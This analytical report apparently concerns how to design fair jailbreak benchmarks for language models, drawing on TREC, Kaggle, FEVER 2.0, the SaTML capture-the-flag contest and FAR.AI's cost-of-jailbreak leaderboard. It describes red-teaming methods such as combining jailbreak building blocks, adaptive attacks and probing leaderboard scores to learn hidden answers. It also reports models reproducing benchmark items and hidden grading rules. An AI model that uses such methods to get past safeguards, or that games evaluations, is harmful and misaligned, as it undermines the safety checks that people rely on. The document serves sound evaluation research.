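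That is a lenient standard, because the private results differed a lot from each other. The filter with the best overall result missed 0.3% of the spam in one private mailbox, 3.4% in another and 11.7% in the third, compared with just under 1% in the public collection. Another filter ranked 8th on the public mail and 3rd, 23rd and 40th on the private sets. The public collection therefore predicted results on someone's mailbox about as well as another person's mailbox would, which is useful but not very precise.

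The track repeated the comparison the next year with nine groups, two new public collections and more recent mail from two of the same people. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) calls the results "generally consistent," although the Chinese public collection was much easier than the others. *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (Lynam, 2009) concludes that the differences did not seriously confound the evaluation, and that the track had validated public collections as research tools. Lynam co-founded the track, so this assessment is not independent.

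In both years, however, the teams had not seen the public mail before the test. The agreement is evidence that partly artificial data can stand in for real data, but not that a public collection stays reliable after researchers have tuned on it for five years. Cormack and Lynam suggested using the 2005 collection for another blind round before releasing it generally. A jailbreak campaign could make a similar comparison by checking whether prompts written by researchers give similar results to attempts by real users that a company cannot publish.

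### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a hidden key contains 100 yes-or-no answers. A team submits a list of guesses and learns that 52 are right. It changes the first guess and submits again. If the score rises to 53, the new answer is correct, and if it falls to 51, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the team can learn the whole key in about 100 submissions without solving any of the questions.

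An organizer can stop this crude method by limiting submissions or rounding the scores. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, mainly does the first. It also splits the hidden answers into two parts, one for the scores it shows during the competition and one for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a team can still inflate its public score with a method that requires no knowledge of the task:

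1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list of answers to 4,000 questions gets about 2,000 right, typically give or take 32. A list that happens to get 2,025 right matches the key slightly more often than chance. This advantage is tiny on any one question, but a vote among hundreds of such lists adds the advantages together. By a rough calculation, a list combined from 500 random submissions should score about 58%, and one from 1,000 about 61%. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers behind the score.

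They tried this on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score rose well above chance, but the combined list got only about half of the other 8,000 answers right. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, made no useful difference.

Every developer already knows that the right response to a harmful request is to refuse it, so a jailbreak test has no answer key to steal in quite this sense. The scores can still mislead a developer who uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally safe, with a true attack success rate of 20%, and the developer tests each on 264 hidden prompts. Chance alone would typically move each result by about 2.5 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates would be about 15% on average. In practice the versions would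 tend to fail on the same prompts, so the effect would be smaller, but the lowest rate would still make the chosen version look safer than it is.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only when its latest submission beats its previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most random submissions therefore reveal very little, and each success makes the next one harder. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a team's score can improve only about 100 times, however often it submits.

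On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the best score can grow with the square root of k/n. With the Ladder, it is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3).

When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the first expression grows tenfold and the second grows by about 26%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), so the room for improvement is limited.

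Choosthe margin in advance is difficult, so another version of the method calculates it. This version compares the new submission with the previous best on each question, takes the standard deviation of the differences, and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. For two versions of a model that respond differently to a tenth of 264 jailbreak prompts, the margin would be about 2 percentage points.

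The Ladder withstood the random submissions in the simulated competition. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where it changed the rankings only slightly. That competition had seen little overfitting, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings that are already sound. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild possibly because teams use the hidden score only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best, which is close to what the Ladder would make them do.

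The guarantee is weak for jailbreak tests because their hidden sets are small. With 264 prompts and 100 submissions, the expression above comes to about 0.26 before any constant factor, which is too large to be reassuring. Applying the Ladder to each team separately also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), which draws on other fields to plan a contest, quotes the organizers of a dental imaging contest who found people doing this. Several accounts had submitted results with identical scores on many test cases, and their owners did not reply when the organizers asked for an explanation.

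When many teams repeatedly test on the same small hidden set, they can overfit to it even if they all use it honestly. Cioppa and colleagues cite the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### Did the leader on MS MARCO overfit?

MS MARCO's organizers relied on rules rather than the Ladder. Each group could submit two runs a month, and only one of them could be a minor variation on earlier work. All submissions were public, so anyone could see if a group was making many small changes. The organizers could also look for overfitting, because every run on the document-ranking leaderboard included results for 45 additional queries from TREC 2020 that did not count towards the public score.

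Craswell and colleagues first checked whether the top run's rank depended on which public queries were chosen. They drew 5,793 queries at random from the 5,793 public ones, allowing repeats, ranked the runs again, and did this 1,000 times. The top run came first 91.2% of the time and never fell below third.

They then did the same with the 45 private queries. With MS MARCO's own labels, which usually mark one correct document per query, the leader's expected rank was fourth by a measure that considers only how high the first relevant document appears, and third by one that credits all relevant documents in the top ten. With TREC's labels, which cover many documents per query, its expected ranks were fifth and sixth, respectively.

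This is only weak evidence of overfitting. With 45 queries instead of 5,793, chance errors are about eleven times as large, so ranks vary more and any leader is likely to drop. Some competing runs may also have used models trained on the previous year's TREC labels, which could separately explain the lower ranks under TREC's labels.

Craswell and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the top run's rank. Its institution had submitted only two runs, while the most active had submitted 12, and the run was still among the best five of about forty when scored with MS MARCO's labels. They worry more about groups overfitting together, because teams share code and copy whatever has worked on the leaderboard. The field as a whole can therefore adapt to one set of queries even if every team obeys the limit. A jailbreak campaign using private prompts as a check would need several hundred of them,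 because a few dozen are too few to distinguish overfitting from bad luck.

### Training on published prompts

Besides tuning to the scores on public test items, developers can train on the items themselves, deliberately or by collecting text from the web without removing them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in the input.

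One of the models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, together with their reference solutions. It had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.17. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four, while two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. Still, exact copies of whole questions and answers are hard to explain except by training on the test.

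Keeping part of a test out of the model's instructions did not always help either. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying the vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them.

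Safety researchers openly train models on prompts from jailbreak benchmarks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a defence on 100 HarmBench requests and their jailbroken versions, then tests it on 100 other HarmBench requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also builds its training data from HarmBench and uses HarmBench to choose between models, but reports attack success on other datasets. Both uses are legitimate, and the second gives better evidence that a defence works on prompts from other sources. But the HarmBench score of a model trained in either way is not comparable with that of a model developed without HarmBench.

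A published judge creates a similar problem. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can optimize against an open judge and raise their scores without making the model more robust. Attackers can also optimize against it, and some of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared used the judge's own model to guide their search.

### How well public benchmarks protect themselves

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) rated 26 popular benchmarks on how likely they are to mislead someone who relies on them. Their rating system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 possible safeguards. One of its five scores is for longevity, or protection against failures that develop over time.

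Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points by reducing either. For example, "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8. Restricting tests on demand reduces its likelihood by 0.7, which earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points. The team adds up these points and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

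Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less for longevity, including six that scored 0. Only two scored above 28. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark that supplies the standard for its jailbreak benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of the ARC puzzles scored 52. Both keep their test items hidden. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the goals of academic researchers, who have good reasons to publish their data so others can repeat the work.

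These scores rate safeguards by expert judgment and do not measure how many months a benchmark remained useful. The BenchRisk team also looked at how quickly models closed the gap to a perfect score on seven benchmarks. Models improved comparatively little on the private ARC tasks between 2019 and mid-2024 and faster on the other six, but the team considers seven benchmarks far too few for a conclusion. Some team members also helped make AILuminate, which is a reason for caution about its first place, although two other benchmarks with the same overlap scored 0 and 21. The low scores of public benchmarks are easier to accept, since anyone can confirm that their items are free to download.

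### Hidden prompts have to go somewhere

The spam track kept its private mail confidential by running the filters where the mail was stored. A jailbreak tester can likewise run a downloadable model, such as those in the MLCommons benchmark, on a computer the tester controls. But many widely used models are available only through their developer's interface, so testing them requires sending every hidden prompt to the developer.

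The company then has the prompts. Its misuse monitoring should flag harmful requests in unusual wording, and its staff may add them to training data without knowing that they came from a benchmark. Testing with many attempts per request makes this more likely, since the same request arrives dozens of times. Neither a cap on the number of scores nor the Ladder prevents this leak, because the company sees the prompts even if it never receives a score.

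The spam track's solution would require the company to hand over its model. Developers of free spam filters had little to lose by doing so, but a company may regard the weights as its most valuable secret. A neutral laboratory could hold both the model and the prompts if both sides trusted it. A contract forbidding the company to store the prompts is easier to arrange, but the tester would have trouble checking compliance.

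The leak also makes comparisons unfair. A company that takes part in the first round has seen the prompts by the second, while a newcomer has not. The simplest solution is to assume that any prompt sent through an interface is no longer secret. The organizer would test all models accessed this way within a short period, before any company could respond, and write new prompts for the next round.

Keeping some old prompts alongside the new ones would help detect training on the test set. The percentages below are invented attack success rates for 400 old and 400 new prompts, written by the same people and tested with the same attacks. The reference model is an open model that the organizer runs locally and has kept unchanged since before the first round.

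| | Last year's prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model | 8% | 22% |
| Reference model | 20% | 22% |

The reference model does 2 points worse on the new prompts, which suggests that they are slightly harder. The company's model does 14 points worse. The remaining 12 points are about three times what chance would typically produce, so the company's model has probably adapted to last year's prompts in particular. If the company had made its model safer in general, the success rate would be low on both sets.

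The reference model is essential here. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a similar comparison between 89 programming tasks and versions that other researchers had modified slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. The model may have adapted to the originals, but the modified tasks may also be harder, and it is difficult to tell without a reference model that had never seen the originals.

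### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping test prompts secret has the serious drawback that outsiders can't inspect them. Outsiders found many of the known faults in jailbreak benchmarks, such as harmless or borderline requests, by reading the prompts. If those prompts had been secret, the faults would probably remain, and the scores would have looked more trustworthy than they were.

Cioppa and colleagues describe the same trade-off for satellite images. They rate permanently secret test data highest for trustworthy scores and lowest for reproducibility. For their own contest they favor a format its proposers call a sealed exam. The organizers keep the tasks secret until the test date, the participants freeze their systems beforehand, and an independent party runs every system with the same program. Afterwards the organizers publish the tasks and the code, and accept that future models may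 train on them. TREC's ad hoc rounds are similar, with a blind test first and open data later.

This approach is probably the best one for the plain requests in a jailbreak test and for the judging rules. Other researchers could then find faults in each round's requests in time to correct the next set. It is less suitable for working attack prompts, which would help people misuse models as well as study them.

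Using new items each round makes scores harder to compare over time, because a drop from 20% to 15% may only mean that this year's prompts are easier. Testing a few unchanged open models each round could correct for this, as frozen copies of SMART did at TREC, and the same models could serve as the reference for detecting leaks. New prompts should also be based on new requests. JBDistill can generate new attack prompts whenever a set is no longer useful, but it starts from public HarmBench requests, which developers can train on directly.

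Outside auditors need access and records to check the parts that remain secret. MLCommons, for example, keeps its attacks, prompts, responses and labels for authorized auditors. An auditor could reread a random sample of the responses to estimate the judge's error rate, or look for requests that are not actually harmful. The organizer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt file before a round, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could then confirm that nobody replaced prompts after seeing the results.

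The stored responses matter most for models available only through a company's interface. An auditor can run an open model again years later, but a company may change or withdraw its model within months, and the tester's records are then the only evidence of how that model responded.

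## Testing against attackers who adapt

Hidden prompts protect a test from developers who adapt to it, but attackers adapt too. In a fixed test, the organizer chooses the attacks in advance and uses the same ones on every system. In an adaptive test, an attacker studies one system and changes the attack after seeing which attempts fail. The distinction depends on whether the attacker gets feedback from the target, regardless of skill. An expert who writes 500 prompts without seeing any replies is therefore producing a fixed test, even though a program that rewrites its prompt after every refusal is adaptive.

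### What success and failure show

As with a pool of attacks, a success proves a weakness, but failure shows only that those attacks fail. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put this mathematically. They define the worst case for an input x as

δ*(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all permitted altered inputs x′,

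where f(x) is the model's output and d measures how far apart two outputs are. An attack tries some of the permitted inputs, so the largest change it finds cannot exceed δ*, and may be far below it. Putting a ceiling on δ* takes a proof that covers every permitted input. Researchers have such proofs for some small image classifiers, but Schwinn and colleagues see major obstacles for language models, which are much larger and have to handle the full complexity of language.

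An adaptive attacker generally gets closer to the worst case, but a failed adaptive attack may mean either that the system is robust or that the attacker is weak. Image researchers checked for weak attacks by letting the attacker change the picture without limit, even replacing it with a different one. If a defence still survived, that suggested the evaluation was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over to language models, since even unlimited attacks could not break some models without considerable manual work.

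Most of the ad hoc defences proposed for image classifiers over the previous decade proved flawed when other researchers retested them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models, where defences that had done well on fixed sets of attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Why the spam track replayed old mail

Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, but they could not respond to the filters tested in TREC's spam track because the organizers replayed recorded mail. Cormack notes that every filter received the same sequence of messages, even in a 2006 task that withheld the correct labels for hundreds of messages at a time to imitate a user who reads mail in batches.

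The results were repeatable because the spam did not change in response to the filters. If it had, a better filter might have faced harder mail, and two filters' error rates would not have been comparable. The drawback was that no spammer could respond to any filter in the track, although the filters could adapt by learning from the labels.

The organizers collected newer mail for the second year. Spam had tripled in one of the private mailboxes and grown by about half in Mr. X's, but they removed the extra spam from his to keep the two years comparable. New mail shows how spam changes from year to year, but the spammers who sent it had never encountered the filters in the test.

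### Builders and breakers

Two shared tasks in language processing included adversaries. One was Build It Break It, The Language Edition, in which teams of "builders" made systems and teams of "breakers" wrote test items meant to defeat them (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*). The systems' main task was to decide whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative.

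1. Builders trained their systems and ran them on 500 new sentences.
2. Breakers looked at the results, took sentences from another set of 500, and altered each one slightly. They submitted the original and the altered version as a pair, with the correct label for each.
3. Builders ran their systems on all the pairs.

One of the organizers' examples pairs "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", since a simple system might take "mad" as a complaint. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. A breaker's score was the average, over all systems, of

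(system's accuracy on ordinary sentences) × (share of the breaker's pairs that broke it).

The weighting gives more credit for attacks on stronger systems. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time against a system that is normally 80% accurate contributes 0.24, while one that succeeds 40% of the time against a system that is normally 50% accurate contributes 0.20.

The definition of a break counts a system as unbroken when it gets both sentences in a pair wrong. The system with the worst overall results on the pairs broke on 26.0% of them, hardly more than the 25.4% for the system with the best. Jailbreak tests have the same problem when models misunderstand the prompts.

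Few teams took part. Two outside teams built three sentiment systems, the organizers added three more, and four teams acted as breakers. A second task, on who did what to whom in a sentence, had one breaker team and no builders. Between 24% and 29% of the sentiment pairs broke each system, and successful pairs tended to break several systems.

The organizers did not exclude invalid attacks before scoring. Reading the pairs afterwards, they found questionable labels and some sentences that breakers had changed far more than intended. A wrong label can make a system look broken when it handled both sentences correctly. Ettinger and colleagues recommend an outside check on labels, at least when another team disputes them, and a clearer definition of an acceptable pair. They also suggest a longer schedule and anonymous entries, because people may not want to submit work for others to break.

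FEVER 2.0 put much of this advice into practice in 2019. Its systems had to label factual claims as supported, refuted or undecidable and find the right evidence in Wikipedia. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) set out the rules beforehand and limited the number of claims from each breaker so that people could check every claim by hand.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report on the result. The organizers hosted eight working systems, three of them new, and breakers could try 50 claims on them twice a day before submitting up to 1,000. A breaker's score, called potency, was

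(share of valid claims) × (average score the systems lost on them).

Dividing the first factor, the share of valid claims, out of the published scores shows that the claims from the team NbAuzDrLqg lowered the systems' scores by 79.6% on average, slightly more than the 78.8% for the winner, TMLab. But only 65% of NbAuzDrLqg's claims were valid, compared with 85% of TMLab's, so it finished third. Without the validity check, NbAuzDrLqg would have won despite having the most invalid claims. Jailbreak contests need the same check, since an attacker can also appear to succeed by changing the request until it is harmless.

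All eight systems scored lower under attack, and their ranking changed. Papelo was seventh on the ordinary test, with 57.4%, but first under attack, with 37.3%. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 9 changed order (32%, a Kendall's tau of 0.36). Some of the gaps under attack were small, so part of the reordering may be chance, but replacing the assessors at TREC changed the order of only about 3% of pairs.

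In FEVER 2.0's third phase, "fixers" received half of the attacks and tried to repair a system, while the organizers kept the other half for testing. The only team to take part raised the system's score under attack from 32.9% to 36.6% without reducing its accuracy on the ordinary test. This is encouraging, but the team had also been a breaker and based the repair on its own attacks, so the gain may be smaller against attacks written by others.

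### Capture the flag

A 2024 contest at the machine learning conference SaTML used a simpler target. Each defending team had to stop a language model from revealing a secret six-character string, which attackers tried to extract. Nobody needs a judge to decide whether an attacker has found the string, though extracting it is not quite a jailbreak because the string itself is harmless. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules and results.

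In the defence phase, teams wrote instructions for the model and could add two filters on its output. The organizers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking whether each defended model could still do ordinary tasks.

In the attack phase, teams first practised on each defence as they liked, with random secrets. Scored attempts came on top of this, with one fixed secret per defence and ten guesses. An attacker who found the secret earned

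(1,050 − 50 × number of chats + a bonus for being early) × 0.85ⁿ,

where n is the number of teams that broke the same defence. A team that needed three chats and was the first of two to succeed got about 795 points. The last factor made defences that few others could break worth more.

| | Build It Break It, 2017 | FEVER 2.0, 2019 | SaTML, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers could learn beforehand | Systems' answers to 500 sentences | Scores on trial batches of 50 claims | Replies in practice chats |
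| Check on attacks | None before scoring | Organizers reviewed the claims | Exact match with the secret |
| Systems or defences | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| Attacking teams | 4 | 3 that qualified | 65 |

The attackers' success rate depends heavily on what is counted. They succeeded in only 4% of the 137,063 chats, but in about 51% of the pairings of a team with a defence, and they broke all 44 defences at least once. Someone with a secret to protect cares mostly about the share of defences broken.

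The organizers' main lesson was that defences need testing by attackers who adapt. The most successful attackers worked out how each defence operated and adjusted to it, and some defences revealed correct guesses by responding differently to them. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats but only about 6% of unsuccessful ones, and Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that tests with a single exchange are inadequate.

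These results slightly underestimate the defenders, who could not change anything once the attack phase began, whereas a company can repair a weakness the day after someone reports it. The contest also covered only short secrets and two models, and the organizers had to change the rules several times while it was running. Still, the failure of all 44 defences is hard to dismiss, because protecting six known characters should be easier than recognizing every form of dangerous advice.

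### The cost of a reliable break

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. They wrote 72 requests for each area, 360 in all.

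The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per area, then on 24 if it had worked on at least half, and on all 72 only if it met that threshold again.

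They then calculated the cost in two ways. The average cost is simply the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The modelled cost is for an attacker who needs only one, and is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

The calculation assumes that the attacker gives each combination a quick trial on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. If an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in 40 works, and a tenth of all combinations pass the quick trial, the attacker needs about 17.5 attempts per combination. Finding one that works then takes about 700 attempts and costs $35. Without the quick trial, the search would cost $206. The team also raises the modelled cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than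 ten different ideas.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Average cost, random search | Modelled cost, with quick trial | Modelled cost, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 | $925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

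The modelled costs are medians over the five areas. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a more than hundredfold spread, from $58 to over $14,000, but this compares an average for one model with a statistical lower bound for another. On modelled cost alone, the figure for the two strongest models is at least 87 times that for Grok 4.5 with the quick trial and at least 15 times without it. The models rank in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more dependable than the size of the gap.

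Grok 4.5's weakest area also depends on which kind of cost is used, so a developer deciding whether to repair cyberattacks first could reach opposite conclusions. In the announcement, cyberattacks are the cheapest area, at an average of $24. By modelled cost, they are the most expensive of the four areas in which the team found anything, at $206.

The $14,200 figure also needs careful interpretation. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. If the draws are a fair sample, that is about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The bound is also $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search found nothing either. It therefore mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and doesn't distinguish the two strongest models.

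The automatic judge missed some real jailbreaks, so finding no universal ones in biology is weaker evidence than it seems. People checked 600 responses and found that the judge had missed 24% of all real jailbreaks and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% in biology, below the 75% bar. The judge's errors can't have been spread that evenly across attacks, since the expert's combinations yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the misses may well have kept others below the bar.

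Timm and colleagues argue that these misses do not affect the comparison between models. That is plausible for Grok and Gemini, because the judge missed similar shares for both. The 200 Claude and GPT responses that people read contained no real jailbreaks. This supports those models' high rank but leaves the judge's miss rate on them unknown.

The testers' skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. However, the two models' weakest areas were nearly the same for random and expert combinations (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. There was only one expert, so how much another would have found is unknown.

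The published costs leave out that skill. They cover what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools would pay to use the model. According to the announcement, they are not market prices.

The leaderboard is also a fixed test, even in its expert version. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that use the target's replies to search for weaknesses, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. They say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop finding weaknesses. Their test is therefore least informative about the two top-ranked models.

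As a measure, cost accounts for the number of attempts and is easier to grasp than a success rate. But a cheap jailbreak may give an attacker very little, and FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. Cost mainly reflects ease of use, so the two approaches could complement each other.

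### Is a fixed benchmark worth agreeing on?

Agreeing on a fixed benchmark may achieve little if attackers change their methods. Developers will repair the listed weaknesses and scores will improve, but attackers will use something that is not on the list. FAR.AI's experience partly supports this concern. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate in public.

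This objection applies only if developers repair known weaknesses, and some have not. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. An attacker did not need to adapt, so a fixed test was enough to reveal the problem. Similarly, according to Schwinn and colleagues, the later evaluations that exposed flawed defences for image classifiers often used standard methods that already existed when the defences came out. Researchers could have caught many of those flaws before publication if they had agreed on a proper test and used it.

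The objection is much stronger for well-defended models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. The weakness had been addressed by the time the model returned on July 1, and two weeks later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. The two results are compatible, but somebody had broken a model that later got a perfect score on a fixed test. It is unclear whether FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations would have revealed the weakness in early June.

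The usual reply is that a fixed set can still detect when a model gets worse and allow comparisons between models, as long as an adaptive round accompanies it. FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.3 and its successor support the first part of this reply. When the same combinations were run on both models, the expert's ten biology jailbreaks no longer worked on the newer one, but it did no better in the other four areas and had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search. An adaptive contest would have shown this less clearly, because attackers might have tried harder the second time.

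Comparisons between models are harder to defend. The varied uses of HarmBench show that sharing a list of requests is not enough to make results comparable. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one small model under several reasonable configurations. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without the model's standard instructions. With 75 successes on 150 requests, they calculate, the true rate could be between about 42% and 58%. The benchmark therefore has to fix the software and settings as well as the prompts, and include enough requests to narrow that range.

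A ranking on fixed attacks may not hold against attackers who adapt. The 0.93 correlation between FAR.AI's random and expert results does little to show that it would, because both sets used the same building blocks and neither was adapted to the target. FEVER 2.0 is a closer comparison, and the order changed a lot there, but its ordinary test contained no attacks, so it does not settle the question either. A direct check would run a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive round on the same ten or so models and compare the two rankings. If they disagreed badly, the fixed set would still be useful for comparing versions of one model, but not for choosing between companies.

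Some organizations already combine the two in part. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models on private items for chemical and biological misuse, using attacks from 19 public red-teaming competitions. Participants find new weaknesses, and the fixed test then shows which other models share them. New comparisons also keep appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces an index that tests, among other things, whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index is meant to help people choose a model, so Artificial Analysis evidently considers comparable scores useful even though attackers adapt.

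Results from adaptive testing depend on which attackers take part and which defences they choose to attack. At SaTML, 65 teams and 44 defences made 2,860 pairings possible, but only 1,186 took place. A defence may have looked strong partly because few teams attacked it. The organizer of a jailbreak campaign could assign attackers to models and give each model the same number of hours and attempts. Including an unchanged older model every year would help show whether the attackers had improved.

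The organizer should report the two results separately, because an average would hide how they differ. Suppose the success rate of the fixed attacks drops from 20% on a developer's older model to 5% on its model a year later, but assigned attackers still need about 30 attempts to break either one. The developer has then probably defended against the listed attacks and little else. After checking that the attackers' new attacks are valid, the organizer can add them to the next fixed set and see which still work a year later.

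## What participants gain and how it shapes results

An organizer can assign attackers to models only if capable attackers take part and developers let people attack their models. Both groups expect to gain something, and their expectations affect which systems they enter, how hard they try and what they publish. Jailbreak testing has four main parties.

| Party | What it can gain | What it risks | Likely effect on results |
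|---|---|---|---|
| Research teams | Papers, data, comparison with other methods | A low rank, or nothing to publish | Flattering comparisons, failures left out |
| Model developers | Early warning of weaknesses, a rank to advertise | Public embarrassment | Entering the best of several versions |
| Independent attackers | Prize money, reputation, job offers, fun | Weeks of unpaid work | Whatever kind of attack pays best |
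| Sponsors | New attacks to learn from, goodwill, a say in what the contest covers | Paying for bad news about their own products | Tests of whatever worries the sponsor |

One organization can be several of these at once, for instance a developer that sponsors a contest on its own models.

### Why teams entered TREC

Most TREC participants were research teams, some of them from companies. They got relevance judgments that none of them could have afforded, a comparison with other systems on the same data, and a conference at which to present their work. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, participants can also read each other's draft papers at the November conference, months before outsiders get the published versions. Nobody peer-reviews these papers, so a team whose idea failed can still publish an account of it.

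According to NIST, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested returned at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits to retrieval researchers. The estimate is less reliable than it looks, because NIST commissioned the study and the team relied partly on asking researchers how much they valued TREC. But companies did report practical benefits. IBM, for example, credited insights from TREC with improving its products.

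The attraction was weaker for companies with better data of their own. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer matched the size of those that search companies used. AI developers with their own red teams may likewise have less need of a shared test to find weaknesses, so publicity may be a larger part of their reason to enter.

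TREC restricts how participants publicize their results. Every participant signs NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which prohibits press releases to national or international media and advertisements based on the results. Marketing literature may mention a result if the claim is accurate, names the measure and refers readers to the full proceedings. Participants may not compare their result on an individual test with that of another named team, and other comparisons between systems require a statistical significance test.

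NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* explains why participants may not advertise that they beat a competitor. A company may enter a research prototype instead of its product, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another, so a ranking of these entries would mislead customers. The rule probably also makes teams more willing to try something risky, since competitors can't use a poor result against them in advertising. NIST can exclude violators from later rounds but accepts no responsibility for their claims, so the rule deters only organizations that want to participate again.

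This rule would be hard for a jailbreak campaign to adopt in full. The public wants to know about the model on sale, not a prototype, and a developer that cannot mention a good result has less reason to enter. The requirements for marketing literature would be easier to adopt. A developer could cite its result as long as it gave the model version, the date, the number of attempts and a link to all participants' scores.

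### When the ranking is public

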